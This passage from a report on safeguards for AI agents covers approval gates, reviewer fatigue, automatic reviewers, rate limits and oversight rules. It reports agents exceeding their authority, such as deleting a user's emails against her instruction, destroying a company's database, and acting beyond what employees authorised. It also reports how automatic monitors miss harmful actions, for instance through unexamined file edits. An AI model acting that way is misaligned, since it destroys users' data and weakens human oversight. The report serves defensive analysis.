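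In a dry run, the software works out which items in the real data a command would affect and lists them without changing anything. A person checks the list, and once they approve it, the software applies the command to exactly those items. This last step is easy to get wrong, because the model may write a new command after the approval, and that command may affect different items.

A dry run that lists 4,000 emails does little good, because nobody will read them all. Dry runs also work badly for actions whose harm depends on how other people respond. A dry run can show the text of an email before the agent sends it, but not what the recipient will do.

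With delayed deletion, the service hides the data at once but keeps a copy for a set period, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows, before erasing it. The owner can cancel the deletion until then. This check tolerates mistakes better than the others because it can work even if both the model and a supervisor make a bad decision when the command is given. But someone has to notice the loss before the period ends, and customers may be without the service until someone does. The agent must also have no credential that lets it shorten the delay or erase the copy early.

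A delay protects only what a service can hold back, so it cannot retrieve a password that an agent has already sent to a stranger. A program can hold an outgoing email for a minute, but holding an emergency alert for an hour would defeat its purpose. Some data should also be erased quickly, such as a customer's medical record that someone has published by mistake.

### Spending and rate limits

A spending limit makes the payment service refuse any payment above a fixed amount, or any that would take the day's total over a ceiling. Tomašev and colleagues suggest low ceilings for agents that are not yet trusted much and fewer restrictions for those with a good record. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If Yue's email service had let the agent delete only ten emails an hour, she would have lost at most ten before she reached the computer.

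The service has to count effects rather than commands, because one command can delete thousands of emails. Even then, a rate limit cannot prevent a single action that does all the damage, such as the PocketOS deletion. A daily spending limit does not stop a long series of small wasteful payments if each day's total stays under it. Users with a lot of legitimate work will also be tempted to raise the limits, and they will probably do it when they are in a hurry.

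### Approval gates and tired reviewers

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a separate system allows it. Usually, the loop software shows the model's request to the user and runs it only if the user agrees. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of its requests, according to Anthropic's account of building an automatic alternative to asking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97 per cent. Neither figure proves that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and for nearly all of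 them the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which it would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

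The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer protecting a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual review performs badly, because it was replacing manual review with an automatic system that interrupts customers less. But the fall in the testers' performance during the session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout. The fall also fits the research on vigilance that investigators cited after the Uber crash.

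Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of these rejections presumably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger, but they show that users read plans. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before the work starts and concerns something the user has an opinion about. A request to run one more shell command, after dozens of others, has none of these advantages.

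### A second reviewer

The reviewer can also be another AI model. In Anthropic's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit them within the project without review. A second model checks most other actions before they run. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, and if it blocks an action, it considers at more length whether the user authorised it. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into approving something. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer way to continue.

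| Test of the automatic reviewer | Cases | Share of harmful actions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee had authorised | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside the company | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, before and after improvements | Not stated | 12%, then 7% |

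The 52 real actions are the most relevant to ordinary use. About nine (17 per cent) got through, but with so few actions, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to the code has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer rarely obstructed harmless work, blocking 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

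The results depend heavily on how clear the danger is. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the cases it should have stopped. Many risky changes got through as file edits, which the reviewer does not examine. The test was designed to be difficult and this account of it is second-hand, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use. But the explanation that file edits go unexamined is consistent with Anthropic's own description of what the reviewer skips.

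A second model may also share the weaknesses of the one it checks, as the two guidance computers on the Ariane 5 had the same error. In auto mode, the agent and the reviewer are both Claude models. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer reduces this problem, but if both models misunderstand what a command does, the command will run.

In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. This is a good argument for automatic review of routine commands, but a weaker one for leaving people out when the stakes are high, because the testers were not the people a company would choose to guard its production servers. Anthropic still advises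 users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model also graded the harm. The comparison supports the experiment's findings but would not be convincing on its own.

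### Automatic stopping

An agent can try another action after a reviewer blocks the first. Claude Code therefore returns to manual approval if its automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is available to give approval, the software ends the process. Tomašev and colleagues propose a broader safeguard, in which a monitor that detects suspicious behaviour cancels the credentials of every agent working on the task. Their proposal would also let agents automatically retry a failed step if its effects can be undone. Otherwise, the system would stop the work or call a person.

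Automatic stopping needs a warning sign, so it offers no protection when a single command does all the harm. It can also leave a job half finished, with some records moved and others not, which may be worse than finishing it or never starting. People can also override the warning, as OpenAI's responders did in June when they let the ExploitGym run continue.

The stop mechanism also has to work without relying on the model. Yue could reach her agent from her phone only by sending it messages, so her stop command was just more text that the model might not follow. A button on the phone that cancelled the agent's access to her email would have let her stop it from where she was.

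### When is a review worth its cost?

Most agent actions don't need a person's attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) made through its service for customers who build their own agents. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way.

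Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying records because of its privacy rules. Anthropic found in its checks that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the figures for oversight are upper limits. The figure for irreversible actions is per call, so the risk over a whole task is higher. A task that takes 200 calls would include 1.6 irreversible ones on average. If the figure is roughly right, a person who had to approve only irreversible actions would get about one request for every 125 actions.

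The following example is illustrative, and all its amounts are invented. A review pays when

chance of harm × chance of catching it × loss > cost of the review

This resembles the *Carroll Towing* formula for negligence, with an allowance for reviewers who miss things. Suppose an agent is about to delete a set of records and a review costs $5 of an employee's time.

| Situation | Chance of harm | Chance of catching it | Loss | Value of the review |
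|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $400,000 | $200 |
| Tired reviewer | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $400,000 | $4 |
| Alert reviewer, with delayed deletion | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $1 |

The alert reviewer is worth 40 times the cost, while the tired one is not quite worth paying for. Delaying deletion changes the result even more, because the only remaining loss is the $2,000 cost of the interruption until somebody restores the records. Even a perfect reviewer would then be worth only $2. A company that can make an action reversible should usually do that before it hires anyone to approve the action.

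The review breaks even if the employee catches 1.25 per cent of harmful deletions. Even the weary testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught about 5 per cent, would prevent $20 of expected loss. But such low catch rates are enough only for an action this dangerous. Suppose the deletion is one of 125 actions and the other 124 are harmless. Reviewing all of them costs $625 and prevents at most $200 of expected loss, or $20 if the volume of requests has lowered the catch rate to 5 per cent. Reviewing only the deletion costs $5 and prevents the same $200.

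An automatic reviewer makes human review less valuable, but not necessarily worthless. If the automatic reviewer catches 89 per cent of harmful deletions, review by an employee who catches half of the rest is still worth about $22. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At that rate, the employee's review would be worth a little over $2.

The answer depends on the chance of harm, which nobody knows this precisely. At 1 in 100,000, even the alert reviewer would be worth only $2. The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. When an agent destroys a rental firm's bookings, much of the loss falls on the firm and its customers, so a software company that counts only its own losses will pay for too few reviews. Liability can correct this by making the company pay for others' losses.

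Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It points out that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. The share of sessions with fully automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users supervise differently. The evidence from its testers supports its objection to blanket approval, but interruption is no substitute for a check beforehand when an action is irreversible, because it lets a user correct bad code but not unsend an email.

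### When approved steps lead to an outcome nobody approved

Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new server and makes three requests over an afternoon. It asks to pause the nightly backup to speed up the copying, then to delete some old backups to make room, and finally to replace the original database with the new copy. Each request is reasonable, and the user approves all three. If the new copy is incomplete, the missing records are gone, although the user never agreed to lose them.

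Huang identified this weakness in the Replit and Kiro cases. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that add-on skills users install in an agent can each pass a safety review and still break a regulation when the agent combines them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an approach they call contract-first decomposition. Before handing over a task, the person or agent in charge must state the outcome precisely enough for someone to verify it. If the outcome is too vague to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the person or agent divides the task into smaller parts until each can pass or fail a definite test. Each part gets its own limits and permissions, and whoever assigned it verifies the result before accepting it.

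In the database example, the contract could require that the new copy contain every record in the original and that a working backup exist at all times. Software can test both conditions. These checks would have blocked the deletion of the last backup, or at least the replacement of the original with an incomplete copy, even though the user had approved each step.

The reply is convincing for outcomes that software can measure, but many useful tasks have no such outcome. MJ Rathbun's operator could not have tested whether a blog post was a fair response to criticism. Huang concludes that a user who cannot specify the outcome has granted the agent a licence rather than delegated a task. That is a fair description, but people will keep giving agents open-ended work because it saves them from having to specify it. They can still name a few outcomes that must never happen, as Leveson's method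 requires. Naming these is usually much easier than describing everything they want.

Dividing a task can also hide the harm it is meant to prevent, because every part may pass its test while the whole does harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. A condition such as "a working backup must exist" therefore has to apply to the whole task while the parts are running.

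One proposal for long chains of agents is the "liability firebreak", a point where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that later agents do or stop and ask the person at the top of the chain for fresh authority. The first option works only if a company stands behind the agent. The second is an approval gate, but the person is more likely to pay attention because it appears only at a few important points.

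Hu and colleagues favour a continuous record that shows how each component affects the risk while the agent is still working. They measure a party's contribution as the difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given the run as it happened) − P(harm, given the same run without that party's choices)

If pausing the backup raised the chance of losing records from 1 to 6 per cent, for example, its contribution would be 5 percentage points. A monitor could add this to the effect of later steps and stop the agent before the final replacement. Preliminary experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that software can estimate such contributions from the early part of a run. But one of the two probabilities describes something that never happened, so the estimate will always be open to dispute. Because pausing the agent does little harm, the estimate may be good enough to justify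 a pause well before it is good enough to assign blame.

### Oversight rules in the EU and Singapore

Lawmakers have to decide how much of this to require. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI take different approaches.

| | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, although its duties do not yet apply | Voluntary guidance |
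| Scope | Systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring and lending | AI agents in general |
| Main concern | Whether people can understand, override and stop the system | Whether an organisation has limited the agent's risks before and during use |
| Main measures | Design that allows effective human oversight, in proportion to the risk | Risk assessment, limited permissions, human accountability, technical controls, testing and continuous monitoring |

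Article 14 is the stronger of the two in that companies will have to obey it. It also indirectly addresses approval fatigue by requiring that supervisors be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness may not be enough to overcome that tendency. The article's scope is also narrow for the cases here, since an agent that sorts email or maintains a small company's database would not normally count as high-risk.

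Singapore's framework fits AI agents better. It covers permissions, which an organisation can restrict in advance, so it does not rely only on human approval. A company that followed it carefully would probably have given the PocketOS agent less access. But the framework is not legally binding.

Huang criticises both Article 14 and Singapore's framework for not dealing with outcomes. Article 14 does not specify whether people should oversee tasks, operations or results. Singapore's framework calls for organisations to identify serious risks and points for intervention beforehand, which does not help when harmless steps combine in a way nobody anticipated.

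The first criticism is a little harsh, because a rule that covers everything from medical devices to recruitment software has to be general, and technical standards can supply the detail. The second is stronger, although continuous monitoring could detect some of these sequences if a company monitored totals as well as single actions. Good intentions alone would not satisfy either set of rules, but a company could probably appear to comply with either just by having an employee click an "approve" button.

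### When a gate only supplies someone to blame

Tomašev and colleagues warn against using people this way, which would make them what Elish calls moral crumple zones. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on liability for AI agents, draws on British law on self-driving cars. Under that law, the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how the car drives while it is driving itself. Responsibility can return to that person only after adequate warning and time to take over. Interface suggests that an agent's request for approval should likewise shift responsibility to the user only if the user can intervene.

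A person needs more than an approval button to be able to intervene. The request has to describe the effect, such as "permanently delete 4,112 emails", because few people can work this out from a line of code. The person also needs enough knowledge to judge the request and enough time to think. An employee whose manager counts approvals per hour lacks that time and has little freedom to refuse. A refusal also has to stop the action, and the agent must not be able to reach the same result by another route. A clerk who has to approve hundreds of technical commands a day may have less control than the Uber operator in Tempe, who at least had a working brake and a clear view. This may be true even if the company's records show that the clerk consented to every command.

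Tomašev and colleagues recommend making important approvals harder, for instance by asking the reviewer to write down a reason, while letting routine actions through. This works only if the demanding requests are rare. It would slow a careless reviewer, but it could also produce a file of formulaic reasons that look to a court like careful judgement.

Yue publicly called her case a "rookie mistake". She had chosen the agent, given it the power to delete and relied on an instruction to restrain it, so she had more control than most approvers. The loss was also mostly her own. But Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, notes that the first use advertised on OpenClaw's website is clearing the user's inbox. Yue had used the product as advertised, and its software had discarded the condition she attached. Its makers were better placed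 than any user to keep such conditions outside the model. Yue is a specialist in AI safety and did not foresee the problem, so the makers can hardly expect their other customers to foresee it.

At the conference Ahmed describes, Kate Crawford called for an audit of the whole "agent train", from the user's request to the final action. At an approval gate, the audit should record what the reviewer saw, how long they looked at it and how many other requests they had handled that day, because a record of the approval alone protects the company but explains very little.

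Another test is whether a different person in the same position would have done better. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command. An employee who does the same after a long series of harmless requests has acted as most people would, and an employer that has read those results can foresee it. The employer can also test its gate by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, much as airports project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to test their security staff. If employees approve most of the fakes, the employer knows that the gate gives little protection, and it would be unfair to blame the person who later approves a real dangerous request.
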